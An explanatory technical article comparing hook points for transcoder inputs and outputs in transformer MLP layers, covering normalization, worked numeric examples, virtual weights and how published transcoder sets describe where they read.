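# Choosing Hook Points for Transcoder Inputs and Outputs in Transformer MLP Layers

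## The MLP layer, its reading points and the transcoder

A transformer language model represents each input token (a word or part of one) as a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer such models from their weights and internal vectors. They have found MLP layers particularly hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. One approach is to train a transcoder, a network much wider than the MLP but with only a few units active on any token, to imitate one MLP layer. Researchers can then study the transcoder's units in place of the original neurons.

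To train a transcoder, researchers must record two vectors per token, its input and the output it should predict. A transformer block has more than one candidate for each. The candidates are only one operation apart, and papers often use the same words for them.

### One block, step by step

The usual description of a transformer block comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Every attention and MLP layer "reads" from the stream through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding its result. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the results so far. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their equations to keep them simple, but it is the part that needs the most care for a transcoder.

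In a common type of transformer block, the attention layer first brings in information from earlier positions and adds it to the token's residual stream. The stream then holds a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, called the residual input. The model normalizes a copy of $x$ and passes it to the MLP, leaving $x$ itself unchanged in the stream. The MLP multiplies the normalized copy by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, which typically produces about $4d$ numbers. It applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each number separately, then multiplies the results by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to return to $d$ coordinates. The model adds this output to $x$, and the next block begins.

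Two kinds of normalization are common. Ba and colleagues introduced the older one, LayerNorm, in *Layer Normalization* (2016). Applied to the residual stream, it is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are vectors that the model learns in training. (Software also adds a tiny constant under the square root, to avoid dividing by zero.) Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, splits the formula into four steps: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, multiply by the gain, add the bias. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor itself depends on $x$.

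Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the centering step was dispensable. Their RMSNorm keeps the rescaling and the gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

In the experiments in "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization", RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. The Llama models use RMSNorm.

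The toy vector $(3, -1, 1, 5)$ illustrates LayerNorm and RMSNorm, with a gain of 1 everywhere and no bias. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, so LayerNorm returns roughly $(0.45, -1.34, -0.45, 1.34)$. Its root mean square is 3, so RMSNorm returns roughly $(1, -0.33, 0.33, 1.67)$. Doubling the vector doubles both divisors, so neither result changes. Normalization therefore removes the length of $x$, and LayerNorm also removes its mean. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this geometrically. Centering projects the vector onto a hyperplane, and the division then places it on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$.

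The length that normalization removes can vary a great deal. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives that the scale of the residual stream grows linearly with depth in an untrained model of this kind. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training and found that the growth becomes exponential. A late MLP can therefore have a far longer residual input than an early one, while the normalized vectors all have about the same length before the gain is applied.

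### Six reading points

A hook point is a named place in the model's forward pass where software can read or replace a vector. Six hook points matter around one MLP, counting the neurons before and after their nonlinearity as one.

| Reading point | How the model computes it | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Residual input | $x$, the stream after this block's attention | $d$ |
| 2. Normalized input | $\tilde{x} = \mathrm{Norm}(x)$ | $d$ |
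| 3. Neurons, before and after the nonlinearity | $a = W_{\text{in}}\tilde{x} + b_{\text{in}}$, then $h = \phi(a)$ | about $4d$ |
| 4. Raw MLP output | $m = W_{\text{out}}h + b_{\text{out}}$ | $d$ |
| 5. MLP contribution | $c = m$, or $c = \mathrm{Norm}_{\text{out}}(m)$ in some models | $d$ |
| 6. Residual stream after the addition | $x' = x + c$ | $d$ |

Many recent models, including Llama, use a gated MLP, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a second linear map of $\tilde{x}$ before applying $W_{\text{out}}$. The reading points stay in the same order.

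Analysing neighbouring points can give very different results, even when a fixed linear map connects them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the neurons just before $W_{\text{out}}$ with the MLP's output in Llama 3.1 8B. Their task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" or "is" after "The parents". They ranked the coordinates of each vector by estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, replaced the rest with their average values and checked how much of the model's preference survived. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output coordinates to preserve the preference. They hypothesise that the individual neuron axes have a meaning that the output axes lack because $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. The comparison concerns single coordinates and involves no transcoder, but it is a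 good reason not to treat "MLP activations" and "MLP output" as synonyms.

Points 4 and 5 are the same vector in most models, but they differ in models that normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues name Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as open models that do this.

### The transcoder

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trace the idea of a transcoder to proposals from 2023 and 2024. They credit the first rigorous evaluation to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Write $u$ for the vector the transcoder reads and $y$ for the vector it should predict. The transcoder computes

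$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,u + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each coordinate of $z$ is a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$, the direction it reads from. To compute $z_i$, the transcoder takes the dot product of that row with $u$, adds a bias and applies the activation function $f$, which in the simplest case (ReLU) turns negative values into zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder vector, the direction it writes to. An active feature adds $z_i$ times that column to the prediction. The transcoder has many more features than the residual stream has coordinates. For example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses 131,072 features for each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 coordinates.

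During training the language model's own weights stay fixed, and the transcoder minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalizes feature activity so that most features are inactive on most tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Paulo and colleagues instead drop the penalty and use a TopK activation, which keeps only the $k$ largest features on each token (32, 64 or 128 in their runs) and sets the others to zero.

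A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same two equations as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input, so $y = u$ and there is only one reading point to choose. An SAE on the raw MLP output can show which features that output contains, but not how the MLP produced them, because those features still depend on the MLP's input through thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinearity. A transcoder computes each feature from the MLP's input with one dot product and one activation function. If it imitates the MLP well, a researcher can use it to follow a computation through the layer.

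The matrices are also used to test what a feature does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changes the feature's value, turning $z$ into $z'$, and adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output while the model runs. The addition only makes sense at the point whose vector the transcoder learned to predict.

The transcoder defined so far is a per-layer transcoder: its features write to the output of the same MLP they imitate. Lindsey and colleagues introduced a cross-layer version in 2024, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, base their analysis on it. In this version a feature at one layer also has separate decoder vectors for every later MLP. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is then a sum over all layers up to it,

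$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

and all layers train together.

Paulo and colleagues proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map straight from input to output, $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}$. They added this map because, while a given set of $k$ features is active, an ordinary transcoder is a linear map of rank at most $k$, but the MLP it imitates behaves locally like a map of much higher rank. The skip term can represent most of this linear behavior, leaving the features to represent the rest. They also say that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ gives a transcoder for the residual stream. This is true if $u$ is the residual input $x$ and $y$ is the MLP contribution $c$, since $x + c = x'$. If $u$ is the normalized input $\tilde{x}$, the identity adds $\tilde{x}$ instead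 of $x$, and the sum is not a vector the model computes.

### Wording that fits several points

Names for these points were already causing confusion in 2024, when an online post presenting transcoders described them as mapping "pre-MLP activations" to "post-MLP activations". One reader assumed this meant the values just before and just after the nonlinearity, both at point 3. After looking at the code, the reader concluded that the post meant the input and output of the whole layer, and suggested describing the inputs as taken just after LayerNorm and the outputs as added to the residual stream.

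It was an easy mistake to make. The source-code page *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, from the interpretability library TransformerLens, lists "pre" and "post" as names for vectors inside the MLP and uses other names for the points around it. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes a transcoder as reconstructing "post-nonlinearity activations" from "pre-nonlinearity activations". Taken literally, that is point 3 again, although in the survey's figure caption the transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output from its input.

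Descriptions of the target can be just as loose. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes its transcoders as taking the residual stream before the MLP block and reconstructing the residual stream after the MLP's computation. That could mean $x'$, or it could be a loose way of saying $c$. Predicting $x'$ is quite a different task from predicting $c$, because $x'$ contains $x$ and the transcoder must use part of its capacity to copy its own input, as an SAE does.

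Even papers with two authors in common describe the input differently. Ameisen and colleagues say that cross-layer features read from the residual stream. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) say that these features read the MLP's inputs, which in the usual block would be the normalized vector.

Some papers state whether their transcoders read the MLP input before or after LayerNorm. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* specifies MLP inputs "post-input-LayerNorm", and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) states that its transcoders for the Qwen-3 models take post-LayerNorm inputs. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a cross-layer transcoder to two layers of a chess model, with encoders that read the "pre-MLP residual stream". It standardizes that vector first, but with statistics taken over many tokens, so a token with an unusually long residual vector still has a long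 one afterwards. LayerNorm would remove that difference in length.

A further confusion comes from the names of architectures. "Pre-norm" and "post-norm" describe where a model normalizes, whatever anyone later trains on it:

$$\text{post-norm: } x' = \mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x' = x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

The original transformer was post-norm. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) says pre-norm is now standard because post-norm models have exploding gradients, which make training unstable. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a more recent arrangement, Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of the module. "Pre-LayerNorm input", by contrast, refers to where a transcoder reads. A pre-norm model has both a pre-LayerNorm input (point 1) and a post-LayerNorm input (point 2), so a "post-LayerNorm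 transcoder on a pre-LN model" is not a contradiction. In a post-norm model, the MLP receives the residual stream directly, so points 1 and 2 are the same vector.

### Two separate decisions

Training a transcoder requires choosing its input $u$ and output $y$. The input determines the space in which the encoder vectors lie and which operations come between an earlier feature's output and a later feature's input. The output determines the space in which the decoder vectors lie, and so where a feature's effect enters the model. Hanna and colleagues note that the input and output locations both affect which features a sparse dictionary finds.

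Each choice also changes the function that the transcoder has to imitate. A transcoder that reads the normalized input and predicts the raw output imitates the MLP alone. If it reads the residual input instead, it must also imitate the input normalization, and if it predicts the contribution, it must also imitate the output normalization, where the model has one. Llama has no output normalization, so the two targets are the same vector and only the input remains to choose. Gemma 2 normalizes on both sides of the MLP, so the two inputs and two targets give four different functions.

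## The case for reading the input after normalization

A transcoder stands in for an MLP. Researchers test one by putting it where the MLP was, leaving every other operation in place, and measuring how much worse the language model predicts the next token. The main argument for the normalized input follows from this role: a replacement part should take the same input as the part it replaces. If $T$ is the transcoder, the two designs predict the same vector from different starting points:

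$$T(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \approx \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) \qquad \text{or} \qquad T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$$

In the second design the transcoder must also imitate the normalization, a one-line formula that nobody needs a sparse network to explain.

### A vector and its double

A transcoder also imitates the normalization badly. For example, in two dimensions, the residual vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, so RMSNorm with a gain of 1 turns it into (1.4, 0.2). Doubling the vector to (14, 2) doubles the root mean square to 10, so RMSNorm again returns (1.4, 0.2). The MLP receives the same input in both cases and must return the same output.

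An encoder that reads the residual stream directly receives different numbers. The table compares two ReLU features with the same encoder vector, (1, 0): one that reads the residual input with a bias of −5, and one that reads the normalized input with a bias of −1.

| Residual input | Root mean square | Normalized input | Feature reading the residual input | Feature reading the normalized input |
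|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.4 |
| (7, 1) | 5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (14, 2) | 10 | (1.4, 0.2) | 9 | 0.4 |
| (7, 17) | 13 | (0.54, 1.31) | 2 | 0 |

The MLP's output is identical in the first three rows, but the feature on the residual input goes from inactive to weakly active to strongly active. The opposite failure occurs in the last row, where the feature on the residual input stays at 2, as for (7, 1), even though the first coordinate that reaches the MLP shrinks from 1.4 to 0.54. It shrinks because an earlier layer has added a lot along the second axis, which makes the vector longer before normalization.

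Training cannot remove the problem entirely. If a ReLU transcoder on the residual input gave the same output for every positive multiple of a vector, that output would have to equal its output at zero, because a ReLU network is continuous. The same would hold in every direction, so the transcoder would return one constant vector for all inputs. A useful transcoder on the residual input can therefore match the MLP only approximately, over the range of lengths in its training data. Even this takes extra features, since a ReLU feature keeps growing as its input gets longer and other features have to cancel the growth. A TopK activation does not help much, because doubling the input selects roughly the same features and roughly doubles their values.

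The effect could mislead people interpreting the features as well as raise the error. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* follows the usual practice of interpreting a feature from the inputs that activate it most. If the transcoder read the residual stream directly, tokens with unusually long vectors would tend to rank higher on that list, regardless of their meaning.

The importance of all this depends on how much residual stream norms vary among tokens at one layer. Norms also grow with depth, but each layer has its own encoder, whose weights can absorb that layer's typical norm. Variation between tokens is harder to absorb, especially when some tokens have extreme norms. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large suite of SAEs and one set of transcoders for the Gemma 2 models. When the team trained SAEs on the residual stream of a chat version of Gemma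 2, they left out the tokens that open the user's turn, partly because those tokens have much larger norms. This protects the training run, but the same tokens appear in real chat prompts that people later study.

The mismatch is even clearer for a skip transcoder, because its linear term, $W_{\text{skip}}u$, doubles when the unnormalized input $u$ doubles, while the MLP's output doesn't change. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders on the normalized input at every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. With the normalized input, the linear term has a fair chance of matching the part of the MLP that behaves linearly.

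LayerNorm removes the mean of the vector as well as its length, but an encoder on the residual input can learn to ignore the mean exactly. If the coordinates of an encoder vector sum to zero, adding a constant to every coordinate of the input leaves the dot product unchanged.

### Inputs of one known length

Normalized inputs also make training easier to set up. Under RMSNorm, they all have length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied, so (1.4, 0.2) has length $\sqrt{2}$. The gain then stretches some coordinates and shrinks others, which makes the length depend on the direction.

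Gain folding restores it. Multiplying a normalized vector $v$ by the gain and then by the MLP's input matrix is the same as multiplying it by one adjusted matrix:

$$W_{\text{in}}(g \odot v) = \big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,v$$

A researcher can therefore move the gain into the matrix and set it to 1 in the normalization without changing the function the language model computes. Lieberum and colleagues did this for Gemma 2 2B before they recorded any training data. The model's width is 2,304, so the transcoder input has a length of exactly 48 at every token and layer. They divided the inputs and the targets by this number. Anyone who uses these transcoders has to fold the gain in the same way, and Lieberum and colleagues supply the loading code.

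Elsewhere in the model, they had to measure the scale first. They report that raw activation norms vary over multiple orders of magnitude between layers and sites. This changes the size of the reconstruction error, which upsets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. They therefore divided all the vectors from each site by a fixed number, chosen to make the mean squared norm 1, so that they could use the same sparsity settings throughout. But like the standardization in *Chessformer*, dividing by a fixed number does not remove the differences in scale between tokens.

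He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, also scaled the transcoder's input and target by separate fixed numbers. They estimated each number from the average norm, to bring that average to $\sqrt{d}$, and rescaled the weights after training so that the transcoder would work on the original vectors. Their input was already normalized, so normalization does not always eliminate this step. The input's length is known in advance only if the gain is folded too.

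Equal lengths also affect the size of the training updates. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature's encoder vector is the input vector $u$ times a scalar that depends on the error. For the same error signal, a token with an input ten times as long produces a gradient ten times as large. With folded, RMS-normalized inputs, no token gets a larger gradient because of its input's length.

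### Encoder vectors next to neurons

If a transcoder reads the MLP's own input, both apply their weights to the same vector, so a researcher can compare the weights directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for 13 open transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Each neuron in these gated MLPs has two input vectors, but Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a strongly active neuron responds mainly to one direction, either the sum or the difference of those vectors. They then looked for transcoder features whose encoder vector matched that direction and whose decoder vector matched the same neuron's output weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for each match.

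They call these neuron features. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the transcoder's features but 57.9 percent of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. So in late layers, much of what a transcoder does is copy individual neurons, which is easiest when the transcoder feature and the neuron receive the same input.

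The correspondence also gives training a better starting point. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized a transcoder's encoder vectors to neuron directions plus a little noise, instead of the usual random vectors. Training reached the same loss sooner and left fewer features that never activate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent. OpenMOSS's *Transcoder (Per-Layer Transcoder)*, a documentation page for the training library Llamascopium, likewise recommends initializing the decoder from the MLP's weights.

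This is weaker support for the normalized input than it seems. Once the gain is folded, RMSNorm only rescales a vector, so an encoder on the residual input could still point in the same direction as a neuron. Its biases and thresholds would not match the neuron's, because they would apply to vectors of varying length. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not train pairs of transcoders that differ only in their input, so we can't tell from their counts how many neuron features the residual input would produce.

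Their results also show that a transcoder can receive exactly what the MLP receives, predict its output tolerably well, and still respond quite differently to a small change in the input. They compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which describe how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05.

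### Who reads the normalized input

Most of the well-known per-layer transcoders read after normalization, although their makers describe the input in different ways.

| Source | Language models | Description of the input |
|---|---|---|
| *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* | GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and 1.4B | "post-LayerNorm input activations to the MLP layer" |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | "just after the pre-MLP RMSNorm" |
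| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, all 32 layers | "the layer-normalized residual stream" |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | "the pre-MLP residual stream (just after the pre-MLP RMSNorm)" |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | "MLP inputs post-input-LayerNorm" |
| OpenMOSS | Example settings for one layer | the hook point `blocks.6.ln2.hook_normalized` |

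Llama and Qwen3 use RMSNorm, so "LayerNorm" in those rows means normalization in general. The parenthesis in the Gemma 3 row matters because McDougall and colleagues omit it a few lines later, where they define the same input as "the pre-MLP residual". Someone who started reading there would record the wrong vector.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the paper that many later projects build on, is even easier to misread in the same way. Its main text uses $x_{\text{mid}}$ for the residual stream just before the MLP and treats it as the input of both the MLP and the transcoder, but an appendix on training details states that the transcoders were trained on post-LayerNorm vectors.

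This shorthand is harmless for the MLP, since "MLP" can include the normalization in front of it, but it changes the result for the transcoder. The paper derives the effect of one feature on a later one by splitting $x_{\text{mid}}$ into the outputs of all earlier layers and taking the dot product of each with the later feature's encoder vector. This works only if the encoder reads $x_{\text{mid}}$ itself. If the encoder reads the normalized vector, the formula leaves out the division done by the normalization. In the two-dimensional example, it would overstate every effect by a factor of 5 for (7, 1) and by a factor of 10 for (14, 2).

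Dunefsky and colleagues knew this. In another appendix, they note that a LayerNorm precedes every MLP and attention layer. They treat it as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vector's lengths before and after the LayerNorm. Someone reimplementing the method could still get this wrong, because the pseudocode omits the constant for clarity, and the appendix defines it as the length before divided by the length after. LayerNorm divides by that number, so correcting an encoder vector requires multiplying by its inverse.

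Transcoders commonly read their input after normalization, but perhaps not always. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes the input as the residual stream before the MLP block, which, taken literally, means before normalization. The wording may be loose, though, because the paper also gives the MLP's hidden dimension as 4,096, when the MLP has 14,336 neurons. The paper also reports that start-of-text tokens made training unstable until the researchers discarded them. Very long residual vectors on those tokens would explain the instability, but the paper gives no cause, and Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues drop the same tokens even though they train their transcoders on normalized inputs.

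### The cost, and the usual reply

The drawback of the normalized input is that the weights alone no longer give the strength of the connection between an earlier feature and a later one. The earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, but the later feature reads the stream only after it has been divided by its root mean square. Suppose the earlier feature contributes (2, 0) and the later one has the encoder vector (1, 0). With the residual input, this contribution adds 2 to the later feature's pre-activation on every prompt. With the normalized input, it adds 0.4 when the whole stream is (7, 1) and 0.2 when the stream is (14, 2).

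The usual reply is to freeze the denominator at its value on the prompt under study, which makes normalization a linear step. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freezes both the denominators and the attention patterns, so its direct effects between features are exact, given those frozen values. Both have to be frozen. McDougall and colleagues mention only the attention patterns when they explain why connections between transcoder features become linear, but their transcoders read after an RMSNorm, whose denominator also depends on the input.

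With the gain folded into the weights, the residual stream and the normalized input of an RMSNorm model differ only by one number per token and layer, the RMS of the stream. Freezing this number omits any influence a feature has by changing the length of the stream. But the connection's dependence on the prompt comes from the language model itself, which divides by the same number before its own MLP, so a fixed contribution from an earlier layer counts for less when the rest of the stream is long. A transcoder on the residual input gives the connection a constant weight of 2, which is simpler than what the model does.

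## The case for reading the input from the residual stream

The constant weight also attracts researchers to the residual input. If the connection between two features has one fixed strength, they can compute it from the transcoder's weights before running the language model on any prompt, and use it to study how the model works in general.

### Writing and reading in one space

The residual stream is a running sum of every layer's results. If transcoders stand in for the MLPs, each active earlier feature $s$ has added its activation $z_s$ times its decoder vector $d_s$. A later feature $t$, with encoder vector $e_t$ and bias $b_t$, takes the dot product of $e_t$ with the whole sum. Its value before the activation function is therefore

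$$e_t \cdot x + b_t = \sum_s z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s) + \text{other terms}$$

where the other terms come from the embedding, the attention layers, the biases and the transcoders' errors. The number $e_t \cdot d_s$ is the strength of the direct connection from $s$ to $t$. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight, because the language model itself does not contain it. It has a clear meaning only if both vectors lie in the same space, so the transcoder must also predict the vector that the model actually adds to the stream.

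In a cross-layer transcoder, all the decoder vectors that a feature writes before the target's layer are in the stream when the target reads it, so they add up:

$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}$$

Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes (0.5, 0) to the output of MLP 3 and (0.3, 0.4) to the output of MLP 4, and a feature in layer 5 has the encoder vector (1, 2). The decoder vectors sum to (0.8, 0.4), so the virtual weight is 1.6. When the first feature's activation is 3, it adds 4.8 to the second feature's pre-activation by this direct route.

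An encoder that reads the normalized input keeps part of this advantage. With RMSNorm and folded gains, all the features at one token and layer share the same divisor, so the divisor does not change which earlier feature contributes most to a later one. With the residual input, the strength of the connection between two features also stays the same from prompt to prompt.

Reading the input from the residual stream also removes a nonlinear step. The transcoder replaces the normalization and the MLP together, so the only nonlinearity on the direct path between two features is the target feature's own activation function. A researcher can then compute direct effects without holding the normalization denominator fixed. Effects that pass through attention are no simpler, because attention layers have their own normalization and attention patterns that depend on the prompt.

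However, this exactness holds only in the replacement model. If a researcher doubles the first feature's activation there from 3 to 6, the second feature's pre-activation rises by another 4.8, regardless of how the residual stream's norm changes. In the real model, the normalization denominator would also change, which would rescale the MLP's input. Ameisen and colleagues compared perturbations in the real model with the same perturbations in a replacement model with frozen denominators. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their magnitudes diverged substantially over further layers. They suspect the magnitudes diverged because the frozen denominators didn't respond to the perturbations.

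### What the constant weights are good for

Fixed weights would be most useful for describing a model's circuits across all prompts, which Ameisen and colleagues tried to do. They listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Because millions of features share one stream, every pair has some dot product, and two features can have a large one without ever being active on the same token. In a sample of 1,000 features and about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.

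Their remedy was to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Many more of the game feature's connections made sense when ranked this way. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the ranking now depends heavily on the activation statistics, and that it handles inhibition poorly.

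This weakens the argument for the residual input. A constant weight was attractive because researchers could obtain it without running the model, but a useful version needs activations from a large body of text anyway. While collecting them, a researcher could also record the root mean square $r$ at the target's layer and use $\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s / r]$ in the numerator. That gives an average connection strength for a transcoder on the normalized input, with almost no extra computation.

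### How Ameisen and colleagues define their input

The best-known transcoders associated with this reading point are the ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. They compute the features at layer $\ell$ as

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

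JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The vector $x^{\ell}$ is defined as the original model's "residual stream activations at layer $\ell$", which leaves unclear whether it is normalized first, or even whether it is taken before or after the layer's attention.

In their instructions for running the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues compute the features "upon reaching the input to the MLP", which comes after attention. But this wording makes it harder to tell whether the features are computed from the vector before or after normalization, because in the usual block the input to the MLP is the normalized vector.

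Their formulas for connections support the unnormalized vector. They describe a feature's direct influence as its activation times a virtual weight that is "consistent across inputs", but that weight would vary if the model divided by a different number on each token. To compute an edge weight, they trace the source's effect to the residual stream at the target's layer and apply the encoder vector there without normalizing first.

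The formulas are still weak evidence because they omit normalization in at least one place where it must occur. Ameisen and colleagues say they freeze normalization denominators, but their formula for the path from one feature to another contains none. Dunefsky and colleagues simplified their equations in a similar way but trained on normalized vectors. Taken literally, Ameisen and colleagues' encoder reads the residual input, but someone reimplementing it can't determine from the equations alone which vector to record.

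### Where the open cross-layer transcoders read

Researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Goodfire, later replicated the method and compared transcoder designs in a post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) lists the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B that accompanied the post, along with EleutherAI's training library, clt-training. The feature browser Neuronpedia has a page for each layer of the Gemma set, such as *4-CLT-HP*, and credits the set to Hanna and Piotrowski.

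Other groups trained their own. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses one with 49,152 features per layer to study how GPT-2 small compares years. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) presents a training library and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) uses cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity. EleutherAI also published a set for GPT-2, *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*.

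| Source | Language models | Description of the input | Taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Gemma 2 2B | "Resid Mid" | Residual input |
| McDougall and colleagues, paper | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | "pre-MLP activations" | Either |
| McDougall and colleagues, model card | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | "residual stream values just before each MLP layer" | Residual input |
| Goodfire | GPT-2 small | "MLP inputs at each layer" | Normalized input |
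| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B | "the input to the MLP" | Normalized input |
| Palit and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | the residual stream "entering layer" $\ell$ | Stream before attention |
| EleutherAI | GPT-2 | folder names such as `h.0.mlp` | Normalized input, if the name refers to the module's input |

"Resid Mid" is the most specific of these descriptions. In TransformerLens, `resid_mid` is the residual stream between attention and the MLP. The label is the only evidence on the Neuronpedia page, whose configuration panel shows "No Configuration Found". It also fits poorly with Hanna and colleagues' description of cross-layer features as reading the MLP's inputs. But people use "MLP inputs" loosely, while "Resid Mid" refers to one point, so the features more likely read from the residual stream.

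The Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders more likely read the normalized input, despite the model card's wording. McDougall and colleagues initialized them with the weights of their single-layer transcoders, which read just after the RMSNorm. On the raw stream, those encoders would produce values that were too large by a different factor on every token, and much of the benefit of that initialization would be lost. McDougall and colleagues describe the single-layer input just as loosely in their paper, so the card's wording may well refer to the normalized vector too. The card is also imprecise elsewhere. The version for the 4B model describes a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although McDougall and colleagues state on the same page that they trained these only for the 270M and 1B models.

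The two papers by Palit and Draye describe the transcoder's input differently. In one, the encoder reads the input to the MLP. In the other, the transcoder receives the stream entering the layer, which in the usual block means before attention. A transcoder there would lack the information that the layer's attention had just brought in from other tokens, and the MLP's output depends on that information. The second description is probably shorthand, so a single phrase is weak evidence of where a transcoder reads its input.

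EleutherAI's folder names match the MLP module's name in a common GPT-2 implementation. Software that records that module's input would get the vector after LayerNorm. Draye and colleagues describe clt-training as a fork of Sparsify, an earlier EleutherAI library, and note that it computes activations during training instead of storing them, but they do not say where in the model it reads its input.

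Anyone with the weights can test a doubtful case by recording both candidate vectors on a few hundred tokens, running the transcoder on each, and comparing the predictions with the real MLP outputs. The wrong input should give a much larger error.

### What a fixed scale leaves uncorrected

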